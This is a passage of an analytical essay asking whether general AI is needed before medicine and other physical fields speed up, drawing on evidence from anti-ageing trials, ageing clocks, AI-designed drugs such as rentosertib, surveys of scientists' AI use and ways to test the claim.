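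ER-100 therefore supports the AI-first claim if the claim means that general AI would make progress faster. It counts against the reading that progress is impossible without general AI, since researchers brought the therapy into people without it. If the later phases begin in 2028 and take as long as the FDA's guide suggests, the company could finish them between 2029 and 2034. That would be 23 to 28 years after Yamanaka's discovery, and the treatment would be for glaucoma, not ageing.

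### A trial that waits for people to die

Suppose a company wants to prove that a drug makes people live longer. Half the volunteers take it and half take a placebo, and researchers count deaths. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, they need about

deaths = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate without it. If the drug cuts the rate by 20 percent, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. The number of volunteers depends on how often they die.

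The best-known plan is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), led by the physician Nir Barzilai. Over about six years, it would give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes either a placebo or metformin, a cheap diabetes drug. Its main outcome is death or one of several serious diseases of old age, whichever comes first.

The table shows why TAME counts diseases as well as deaths. It is based on the assumption that, at the start and without the drug, volunteers aged 65 to 79 have a 2 percent yearly risk of dying and a 5 percent yearly risk of either dying or developing one of the diseases. The assumed yearly risk of dying for 50-year-olds is 0.4 percent. The calculations also assume that all these risks double every eight years and that each trial lasts four years.

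| What the drug does | Volunteers' age | Outcome counted | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 20% at once | 65 to 79 | Death | 7,700 |
| Cuts the risk by 20% at once | 50 | Death | 37,000 |
| Cuts the risk by 20% at once | 65 to 79 | Serious disease or death | 3,300 |
| Halves the risk at once | 65 to 79 | Death | 950 |
| Slows ageing by 10% | 65 to 79 | Death | More than 1 million |

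With only 3,000 volunteers, a trial that counted deaths would take nearly 9 years in the older group and about 22 years in the 50-year-olds. Counting diseases as well as deaths brings the number close to TAME's.

The last row is the most discouraging. A drug that slows ageing by 10 percent would give a 65-year-old more than a year of extra life. But after four years, the volunteers would be biologically only 0.4 years younger than the placebo group and their risk of dying about 3 percent lower, which is too small a difference for any feasible trial to detect. A drug that repairs damage and lowers a 70-year-old's risk of death to a 62-year-old's would halve the death rate, and a trial could detect that with 950 volunteers. So Amodei's argument that strong drugs need only small trials applies to rejuvenation, if anyone achieves it, but not to drugs that only slow ageing.

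Lack of money has held TAME back more than lack of ideas. Barzilai and his colleagues discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015, but ten years later they had not enrolled anyone. Metformin has no patent, so no company would profit from a good result. The drug may also be a poor choice. It did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice in a careful American testing programme, but rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, did.

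### Telling age from a blood sample

A reliable surrogate endpoint would shorten these trials, as bone density has for osteoporosis drugs. The leading candidates are ageing clocks. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath built one that estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 places in their DNA, with a typical error of 3.6 years. Like a polygenic score, the estimate is based on a weighted sum, in this case of the share of cells tagged at each place. Horvath trained his clock to predict people's age in years. A clock that did this perfectly would be useless as a surrogate endpoint, because it would give the same result for a sick 60-year-old as for a healthy one. Later clocks, such as GrimAge, were trained on time until death instead and are much better at predicting who will die soon.

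Even if an ageing clock predicts death, turning it back may not lengthen life. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer. Researchers can't check whether turning a clock back lengthens life until they have some treatments that do so by slowing ageing.

Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In a trial called CALERIE, about 200 healthy adults either cut their calories for two years or ate as usual. Waziry and colleagues reported in 2023 that cutting calories lowered readings on a clock called DunedinPACE by 2 to 3 percent but did not significantly change readings on two others, GrimAge and PhenoAge. A company that could choose its clock after the trial would be tempted to choose the one with the best result. Measurement error is also large enough that an older clock's readings can differ by as much as nine years when a laboratory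 tests the same blood sample twice.

Clocks are especially doubtful as evidence for therapies like ER-100, because reprogramming works by changing the DNA tags that the clocks measure. A younger reading could mean that the cell is healthier, or only that the therapy has changed the tags. Life Biosciences lists restored tags among its animal evidence, but its tests of sight are more convincing.

Governments could start improving the clocks now. Past trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs stored blood from thousands of people, and researchers know who later fell ill or died. They could test that blood to find out which clocks would have shown the drugs' benefit early. This would take money and access to the samples, and perhaps specialised AI to build better clocks. The results would not prove that a clock works for drugs against ageing itself, but a clock that missed the benefit of statins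 would be a poor candidate for testing such drugs.

### Shorter lives, shorter trials

Dogs share people's homes, develop many of the same diseases and grow old in about a decade. If 15 percent of the old dogs in a trial die each year, the trial needs about 1,900 dogs and three years to detect a 20 percent cut in the death rate. The same test in people aged 65 to 79 takes 7,700 volunteers and four years. Because dogs age much faster than people, a drug that only slows ageing would also have time to make a visible difference.

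The Dog Aging Project, run by American universities, is testing rapamycin and plans to enrol 580 dogs. On the same assumptions, that is enough to detect a drug that cuts deaths by about a third, but the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. Loyal, a company in San Francisco, has enrolled about 1,300 dogs to test a daily pill called LOY-002. In February 2025 the FDA accepted that the pill had a reasonable expectation of working. This is one of the requirements for conditional approval, which would let Loyal sell the drug for up to five years while it finishes the trial.

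Dogs are a better guide than mice, since pet dogs live in ordinary homes and die of many causes. But they rarely have the clogged arteries that cause most heart attacks in people, and many die of cancer. A drug that lengthened dogs' lives would still need a human trial, though the result would justify one and help the drug's developers pay for it.

### How investors shorten the wait

A company that tried to treat ageing itself would wait a very long time for results, since someone who starts taking a preventive drug at 50 may not benefit until 75. Companies mostly avoid this delay by choosing a disease that old people already have. Life Biosciences' chief scientist told Scientific American that the company is proceeding "one age-related disease at a time". A glaucoma patient can tell within months whether the company's treatment, ER-100, works.

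Even so, investors wait a long time. Google's founders set up Calico to study ageing in 2013, and it has yet to bring a drug to market. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion. Life Biosciences started in 2017, and DeepTech reports that the $80 million it raised this year should last until the second half of 2027, several years before it could sell anything. If its first sales came in 2031, each dollar invested in 2017 would have to return about $3.80 to earn 10 percent a year. Very rich backers can wait that long, which may be why so much of the money comes from people such as Larry Page, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman.

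### Longevity escape velocity

Aubrey de Grey popularized the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. In a 2004 radio debate, Sinclair said that medicine could extend human lifespan only modestly, perhaps by 30 percent. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) sided with Sinclair's opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thought that modest success would lead to much more. On this view, the first treatments need not be very good, because if they give a 60-year-old 20 more years, researchers have 20 years to produce better ones.

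Medical progress would have to add slightly less than a year of life expectancy per year to keep people's remaining years from falling as they age. In 2019, a Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live about 24.6 more years, and one of 66 about 23.7, a difference of 0.9 years. Between 1990 and 2019, progress in medicine and public health added about 0.16 years annually to Japanese women's remaining life expectancy at 65. That is among the best records in the world, but progress would have to be five or six times as fast to make up for each year of aging.

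Forecasts of when this will happen have a poor record. De Grey wrote for the BBC in December 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 "might be 60 already". That person would now be about 82. In 2021 he put the chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036 at 50 percent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in a 2024 book that people who look after their health diligently could reach it around 2030, and he expects AI to be the reason. In 2000 Olshansky bet against the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks someone alive then will reach 150, and the bet won't be settled until 2150.

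Trial length matters because the longer each round of research takes, the more its treatments have to achieve. If new treatments arrive every 12 years, as in the invented drug project, each round has to make people about 11 years younger, which means cutting death rates by 61 percent. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, rounds take 7.5 years and each has to cut death rates by 44 percent. If trials also take half as long, rounds take 4 years and the required cut is 27 percent. By comparison, medicine and healthier habits together took 29 years to cut death rates after 65 by 30 percent.

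Several treatments could arrive in the same round, so no single drug has to achieve all this. Their effects might add up if each repaired a different kind of damage. Doctors would still need more trials to find out whether old people can safely take them together.

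## Whether the AI of 2025 and 2026 has sped up work outside the computer

The shorter rounds of treatment in that calculation depend on AI making laboratory work ten times as fast. By late 2026, AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the leading AI companies' code. If biology and engineering were slow mainly for lack of intelligence, they should be starting to speed up too. Scientists report getting more done, but the gains are modest and come mostly from desk work.

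### Why mathematics moved first

When an AI system proposes a proof, a program can check each step against formal rules, and the system can try again at once if a step fails. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that an AI can predict what a new protein does just as quickly, but then someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who studies how scientists use AI, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that computational fields can "close the entire loop in silico", meaning without leaving the computer.

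Scientists' use of AI follows the same divide. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, its AI model. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that computer science has 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 percent of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time but made up less than 12 percent of sessions, and scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks.

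The study's economists also modelled how much AI could raise output. With its present abilities, it would roughly double output in statistics and computer science. If it took over every step that isn't physical, output there could rise 15- or 16-fold. They present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Fields with more physical work could gain much less. If researchers spent 28.6 percent of their time on physical work and AI did everything else instantly, their research would go only 3.5 times as fast.

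Mathematicians face a bottleneck too. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) recounts the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI may produce proofs faster than people can understand them. But a proof can still be correct even if nobody fully understands it, whereas nobody knows whether a drug works until it has been tested.

### Where the figures of 2, 25 and 100 come from

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that current systems could speed up medical research by about 2 times. General-purpose AI here means systems, such as language models, that handle many kinds of task but need not be general AI. Future systems might reach a speed-up of 100 times for cognitive tasks, such as reading and analysis, and 25 times for physical work in the laboratory.

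The team drew these speed-ups from 20 figures reported in 16 publications, not from its own measurements. Most of the figures fell into two clusters, one below 3 times and the other above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones. The team based its estimate for current AI on the lower cluster and its estimates for future AI on the higher one, for which it chose 25 and 100 times as fairly cautious values.

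The largest reported speedups are for single tasks. One system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a human editor. Another completed a gene activity analysis in 5 minutes, compared with 10 to 12 hours for specialists. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as many as a person could, partly because it handled 16 samples at once. Running samples in parallel increases throughput, but each experiment may take as long as before.

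Whole projects speed up much less than single steps. One company runs a laboratory that customers control over the internet. It claims to produce data in 24 hours that would normally take three months, which is 90 times as fast, but it says the average time to publish a paper only halved, from about two years to one. A protein-engineering project that could in theory have finished in one or two weeks took six months, including shipping delays.

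Hebenstreit and colleagues then worked through a hypothetical 36-month project, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for things AI can't speed up, such as cell growth. The last row of the table shows their method applied to a project with more waiting.

| Case | Length in months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 | 1 |
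| Cognitive and laboratory work both 2 times as fast | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast, laboratory work unchanged | 12.2 | 3 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 | 10 |
| The same, but with 9 months of waiting instead of 3 | 9.4 | 3.8 |

The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the estimates for future AI were too high for running experiments, and seven thought they were too high for coming up with hypotheses. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought those estimates were too high as well. The researchers found large gains more plausible for writing papers and getting ethics approval. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes "a definite time".

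Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions. Their doubts about hypotheses already look too strong, since many scientists now have more hypotheses than they can test, but their doubts about experiments have held up better. Hebenstreit and colleagues also assumed that scientists would keep doing the same kinds of experiment. A simulation good enough to replace some of those experiments could save more time than estimated, which matters to Amodei's argument.

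### Seven hours a week and a growing backlog

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the best evidence about scientists in general. The 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that is enough time for about 18 percent more work, which is far less than double.

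Some of the saved time goes to checking what the AI produced. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time on checks. In health and life sciences, where scientists reported the most checking, a check can require a laboratory experiment.

In the same survey, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. We would expect this if AI sped up thinking more than testing.

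But only 24 percent of the scientists surveyed said that physical experiments and data collection limited progress most. This was still the most common answer, and the share rose to 30 percent in physical sciences and engineering. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions. Hall notes that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI.

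AI may be helping laboratories indirectly. A biologist who uses it to write grant applications faster, for example, can spend more time at the bench. DeepTech reports that scientists put about a fifth of the time AI saves them into experiments and data collection. That is about 1.4 hours a week, on top of the nearly 8 hours that scientists in many fields already spent on this work.

A growing backlog can be useful too. DeepTech describes a hypothetical laboratory that comes up with 10 promising ideas a month and can test 8. AI raises the number of ideas to 100, but the laboratory can test only 10, so it tests just a quarter more than before. However, it can now choose the best tenth of its ideas instead of the best four fifths. If the scientists' ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with the true quality of the ideas, then by the bell-curve model used earlier for drugs, the average idea they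 test would be 0.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, up from 0.14.

This assumes that AI's ideas are as good on average as the scientists' own. Codreanu told Gamble that his team had not examined the quality of the AI's ideas, though he suspected many were worth considering. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that choosing what to test becomes a central problem once reasoning is abundant, and that the choice should take account of plausibility, cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Scientists may not choose that way, since about half of those in the survey said AI encouraged them to pick safer projects, which are less likely to lead to the major discoveries that Amodei hopes AI will multiply.

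### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug for which AI helped both to find the target protein and to design the molecule. It was developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, mostly in older people, and usually kills within a few years. Software from the company Insilico Medicine searched for proteins involved in both scarring and ageing and picked out one called TNIK. Another program then proposed molecules to block it.

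Insilico had a drug candidate ready for final safety tests in animals after 18 months and reached human trials in under 30 months, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Hebenstreit and colleagues say reaching a candidate usually takes at least five to six years, so the company saved about four years. The true saving may be smaller, because cancer researchers had already made molecules that block TNIK, the drug's target.

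| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico begins the project | 2019 |
| The company selects the molecule | Early 2021 |
| A volunteer takes the first dose | November 2021 |
| The first patient joins phase 2a | June 2023 |
| Insilico announces the phase 2a results | November 2024 |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes them in full | June 2025 |

Phase 2a is a small, early version of phase 2. In this trial, doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. In the groups taking the drug, 72 to 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent in the placebo group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

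The lung results were promising but uncertain. Doctors measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. Among the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, it rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 millilitres in the placebo's favour to about 250 in the drug's. The 60-milligram group also did best of the three dose groups, and picking the best group tends to exaggerate a drug's effect.

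In 2026, researchers went back to blood samples from 42 participants and measured 2,841 proteins in them. They ran the results through six protein-based ageing clocks, and all six pointed towards a younger age in patients taking rentosertib (Garth, 2026, *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*). Such agreement is unusual, but the results are not six independent pieces of evidence because the clocks all used the same blood samples.

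Garth notes a more serious problem, which is that the drug may make patients' blood look younger only because their lungs are healthier, not because it slows ageing. Researchers could investigate this by running the clocks on patients who take one of the older drugs for the disease. If those patients' blood looked younger too, the clocks would probably be detecting healthier lungs. If it didn't, rentosertib would become a more interesting candidate for treating ageing, and an ordinary lung trial would have produced that lead at little extra cost.

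AI saved time before human testing, but there is little sign that it saved any afterwards. The drug took three years to get from its first dose to its phase 2a results, longer than all the work before the first dose. Phase 2a took 17 months from its first patient to its first results, though each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Most of the rest went on finding patients, waiting for the last ones to finish and analysing the data. AI could plausibly shorten some of this.

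Nerandomilast, a recent rival drug for the same disease, entered phase 3 in 2022, and the FDA approved it in October 2025. If rentosertib started phase 3 in 2026 and went as quickly, it would win approval in about 2029, ten years after the project began. OpenAI says it usually takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval, so a threefold speed-up at the start would have made the whole project 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

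### The record of other AI-designed drugs

By late 2023, companies that specialise in AI and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials, and 67 were still in trials, according to OpenAI. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, who made that count, found that 21 of the 24 molecules that had finished phase 1 had succeeded, as had 4 of 10 in phase 2. The FDA's estimates for drugs in general are about 70 percent in phase 1 and 33 percent in phase 2.

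The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that people tolerate well. The phase 2 sample, with 4 successes out of 10, is too small to show whether AI makes any difference. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

OpenAI reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 by mid-2025. In December 2025, the Japanese company Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Chemists designed it using both physical simulation and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. The trials had begun about two years earlier, which is within the FDA's usual range for phase 3.

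Other companies have had disappointments. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* that Recursion, an AI drug company, ran a mid-stage trial of a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. The drug was safe, but there was little evidence that it worked. Recursion later shelved three of its drugs to cut costs. A pharmacologist told Rogelberg that AI companies usually speed up only a small part of the process, such as screening molecules.

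AI has already helped one treatment reach patients quickly. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID. The FDA authorised emergency use nine months later and gave full approval in 2022. Doctors already knew the pill's side effects and, as with the COVID vaccines, trials could quickly show whether it worked, but a new drug for ageing would have neither advantage.

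### Trials, laboratories and rockets

Clinical trials were getting longer before the current generation of AI arrived. OpenAI reports that they took an average of 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 and 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018. It also cites an estimate that AI could cut this by more than 20 percent, for example by finding suitable patients and spotting failing treatments sooner. A 20 percent cut would save about 18 months and leave about six years. That would be valuable, but the estimate is a projection rather than a measurement of trials that used AI.

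Regulators have started to accept AI in trials. In December 2025 the FDA approved the use of AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps doctors judge liver disease from tissue samples. Faster and more consistent readings could save work and perhaps reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but they don't make the liver heal faster.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

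Money is now going into this problem. DeepTech reports that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory near San Francisco. The US National Science Foundation has also given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory where AI designs proteins, machines make and test them, and the results go back to the AI. The university plans to test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, about 200 a day. The results would ease the shortage of data for specialised AI, though mostly for proteins.

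Measurements of AI speeding up physical research are hard to find, and the best-known one can't be relied on. In 2024 an MIT student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more new materials when they used AI. MIT later reviewed the work and announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

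Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, surveyed scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Reading and writing made up more than half of these scientists' scientific use of ChatGPT.

More recent systems can suggest treatments as well as summarise papers. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, a system that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin took hours to do reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. People still had to carry out the laboratory tests, and the treatment would need trials in patients.

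Rocket tests give results quickly, so any help from AI should show up there before medicine. SpaceX's test flights show no clear sign of it. The company flew Starship twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times in 2026 by mid-November. The number of flights is a crude measure, because the later ones were more ambitious and AI may have helped engineers prepare for them. But if designing and programming had been the main causes of delay, better AI should have allowed SpaceX to fly more often.

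### Too early to see, or waiting for tests

One explanation for the small gains is that physical projects take years, so the benefits of recent AI haven't had time to appear. This is clearly true of new medicines. A company that started looking for a drug in January 2025 and matched Insilico's pace would give its first volunteer a dose in about mid-2027. The drugs with trial results today come from much older AI. Insilico began work on rentosertib three years before ChatGPT came out. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the models of 2025 and 2026 from the lack of approved drugs.

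The other explanation is that AI has moved the bottleneck from thinking to testing. The survey supports this better than the drug record does, because scientists can notice a growing backlog of untested ideas within months. Rentosertib's history also fits this explanation, since the company saved years before the trials, but the first two phases then took three years. If the only problem were that the projects are young, there would be no particular reason for the time savings to stop when human testing begins.

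Both explanations are probably right about medicine. More AI-designed drugs may well reach trials in the next few years but, as Teslo points out, better design does not shorten a trial. Companies and governments can relieve part of the bottleneck by building more laboratories, and a growing backlog gives them a reason to build them.

A supporter of the AI-first claim could reply that today's AI still can't manage a laboratory as well as a good professor, and that general AI would. Better management could shorten the months that trials lose to recruitment, or the weeks that laboratories lose to shipping. But AI can already solve mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades, and laboratory work has sped up far less. This is evidence that a shortage of clever reasoning isn't the main thing holding biology back. To make biology fast, general AI would have to speed up testing as well.

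## How to test the claim

Slow laboratory progress in 2026 fits more than one view. People who hold the AI-first claim expect it to stay slow until general AI arrives, while people who blame trials, rules and money expect it to stay slow even after that. To find out who is right, both sides would have to agree on what counts as general AI and write down their predictions before the results come in.

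### One history and many causes

We can't observe the same years both with and without general AI, so we can only compare the years before it with the years after. Other things change over that time too. For example, the FDA has recently accepted bone density as an endpoint in osteoporosis trials and dropped its usual demand for two pivotal trials. If drugs reach patients faster in 2033, the reforms, AI or both could be the reason.

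Funding also changes. Rogelberg reports that venture investors made more than 40 deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion. In 2025, up to September, they made fewer than 20, worth about half as much. AI improved enormously in that time, so someone who compared AI's abilities with these companies' output might see no connection only because funding fell. Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion in November 2026 could lead to the opposite mistake, crediting better AI for results that came from more money.

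Nobody knows which years will count as "before" general AI, either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters' predictions over time. Two of the best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their predictions for general AI to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026.

### When general AI counts as having arrived

The heads of AI companies give similar dates for general AI but mean different things by it. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He repeated that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such AI might arrive within one or two years.

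Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he shortened his forecast for general AI during 2026, from 3–5 years away to 2–3 years by October.

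Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, uses two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. "Full AGI" can also match exceptional feats such as inventing a scientific theory. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

A supporter of the AI-first claim who switches between these thresholds can make the claim fit anything that happens in the years between them. Suppose minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI in 2032. If new medicines start arriving much faster in 2030, the supporter can point to minimal AGI and say that general AI came first. If medical progress is still slow in 2031, the supporter can point to full AGI and say that general AI isn't here yet.

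People already disagree about what counts as general AI. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, complains that Legg now requires only better than typical human performance on cognitive tasks. Marcus says this redefinition "dramatically moves the goal posts" from where the two men had put them a year earlier.

The best threshold to fix in advance comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.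 The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human. General AI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

This definition suits our purpose because it is about work, including the work of biologists and trial managers. It doesn't mention any effect on medicine, so the AI-first claim can't become true by definition. The 2025 standard also doesn't change if AI makes professionals better at their jobs. *A Definition of AGI* offers a more measurable alternative, which compares AI with a well-educated adult using a psychological theory of human abilities. But a system could pass tests of memory and reasoning and still be bad at running a laboratory.

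Under the panel's definition, one hard-to-automate occupation could delay the date by years. A footnote in the Institute's post gives a different threshold, better than top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone using the test should therefore quote the full wording.

Supporters of the AI-first claim may think this threshold is too high. They can choose a lower one if they do so now, but they will then soon have to explain why medicine is still slow even though general AI has arrived. A high threshold leaves more years in which a breakthrough could come before general AI and refute the claim.

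### The record before 2023

General-purpose AI was of little use to scientists until about 2023, so any field that began progressing quickly before then did so without it. This disproves, for that field, the strongest version of the claim, which is that fast progress is impossible without general AI. Space launch is one such field, as Falcon 9 shows.

Slow progress would prove much less. Ageing research was slow before 2023, as we would expect if general AI had to come first, but people who blame trials for the slow pace would have expected the same. People who trust current tools can say that the tools were too new.

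The test is also easy to rig by choosing the field after seeing which one succeeded. Max H's list from November 2023 helps because he wrote it before anyone knew how its items would turn out. A fair judge would score the whole list, including nuclear power and land taxes, not only the rockets.

Judges should also date an advance by its discovery, not its approval. *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (Kim and Burch, 2026) describes ER-100 as the first cell-reprogramming drug the FDA cleared for human testing. Its results in mice date from 2020. If the drug restores patients' sight in the 2030s, researchers will have made the main discovery without capable general-purpose AI, even if AI helps to run the later trials.

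### Timing each stage

A better test for medicine is to measure how long each stage of research takes and see whether AI shortens only the stages it can do. Hebenstreit and colleagues provide a starting point by dividing a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. They class eight as cognitive and only one, running the experiment, as physical. They count ethics approval as cognitive, although much of it may be waiting for a committee to meet. Anyone timing the stages should record such waiting separately, because faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

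Economists make this kind of comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that something affected, then subtract the change in a group that it didn't affect. The averages below are invented.

| Months per project | Projects finished 2018–2022 | Projects finished 2028–2032 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages AI can do | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Stages AI can't do | 30 | 27 | −3 |

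The estimated effect of AI is

(12 − 20) − (27 − 30) = −5 months

The three months saved in the second row are an estimate of the effect of everything that helped both kinds of stage, such as more money or simpler rules. If those causes also saved three months in the first row, AI saved the other five. If they instead cut both rows by 10 percent, the first row would have fallen to 18 months without AI, and AI saved six.

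The method works only if both rows would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check this by applying the method to two earlier periods, such as 2013–2017 and 2018–2022, when AI could do little in either row. The result should be close to zero. If it isn't, desk work was already changing at a different rate from laboratory work, and the later estimate can't be trusted.

A growing backlog causes a subtler error. Suppose AI produces so many ideas that projects wait two months longer for laboratory space. Without AI, both rows would have fallen by five months, the first to 15 months and the second to 25 instead of 27. AI saved three months at the desk but added two in the laboratory, so it shortened the whole project by only one month, not five.

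This test becomes most useful once general AI has arrived by the agreed definition. If the AI-first claim is right about biology, the second row should then start to shrink quickly, because general AI would run laboratories and trials much better than people do. If trials, rules and money set the pace, the second row should shrink only when one of those changes. In the example, that row accounts for 27 of the remaining 39 months, so changes to it matter far more than saving more time at the desk.

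### The same AI under different rules

Companies in different countries can use much the same AI but must follow different rules, so comparing countries can separate the effect of rules from that of AI. Australia's lighter approval process for early trials is the obvious test case, but Teslo has only an informal estimate of the time it saves. Researchers could instead count the days between a company's last animal study and its first human dose.

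If companies send their simplest drugs to Australia, trials there will start sooner whatever the rules are. Comparing similar drugs from the same company would help with this problem. Differences in health between Australians and Americans wouldn't show the effect of the rules, because a drug tested in Australia can also be sold in the US.

Studying a rule change within one country avoids some of these problems. Before 2026, companies usually ran two large trials for some diseases and only one for others. If the FDA's new policy matters, development times should fall more in the first group, even though the same AI is available for both. But companies could often run the two trials at the same time, so a small difference would not show that rules in general are unimportant. Embryo screening allows a simpler comparison. American and British parents could use the same polygenic scores, so a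 large gap in how many use them would be mostly due to law and price.

Starship allows no such comparison because one company flies it from one country. In the LessWrong thread under Max H's post, a reader argued that SpaceX would be significantly further ahead if it didn't have to wait for the aviation regulator and the wildlife agency. Researchers could check this by counting the days when permission was the only thing holding up a finished rocket.

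### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts become evidence once somebody scores them. The commenter in the same thread who offered odds of 999 to 1 was talking about the next 60 to 100 years, so nobody can score that forecast before 2083. Forecasting questions that end in 2030 or 2035 are more useful.

Several relevant forecasting questions already exist. Jgalt's *Will a senolytic therapy be approved for commercial sale* (2018), on the prediction site Metaculus, is about senolytics, drugs that kill the worn-out cells that build up with age. In June 2025 forecasters gave a 54 percent chance that the FDA would approve one before 2030. A year later the figure was 33 percent, according to Metaculus' *Funding for a study of anti-aging properties of the diabetes drug Metformin?*, which lists it among related questions. The shorter time remaining would have lowered the chance to about 45 percent if an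 approval had been equally likely at any time before the deadline. The rest of the fall suggests that forecasters had become more pessimistic, during a year in which AI improved quickly. The metformin question, about whether anyone would fund the study, ended with the answer "No".

A forecasting question about launch costs can be too vague to resolve. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest cost per kilogram* (2020) asked for the lowest cost of reaching orbit before 2025. The median forecast was $723, and Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous". A good question needs to specify either the company's cost or the customer's price, and name a source for the figure. Metaculus' *What will be the heaviest payload (in kg) put into LEO* lists another question, about which technology will first bring the cost below $100 a kilogram. Forecasters gave conventional rockets an 87 percent chance, but AI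 might or might not have designed those rockets, so the forecast doesn't measure AI's role.

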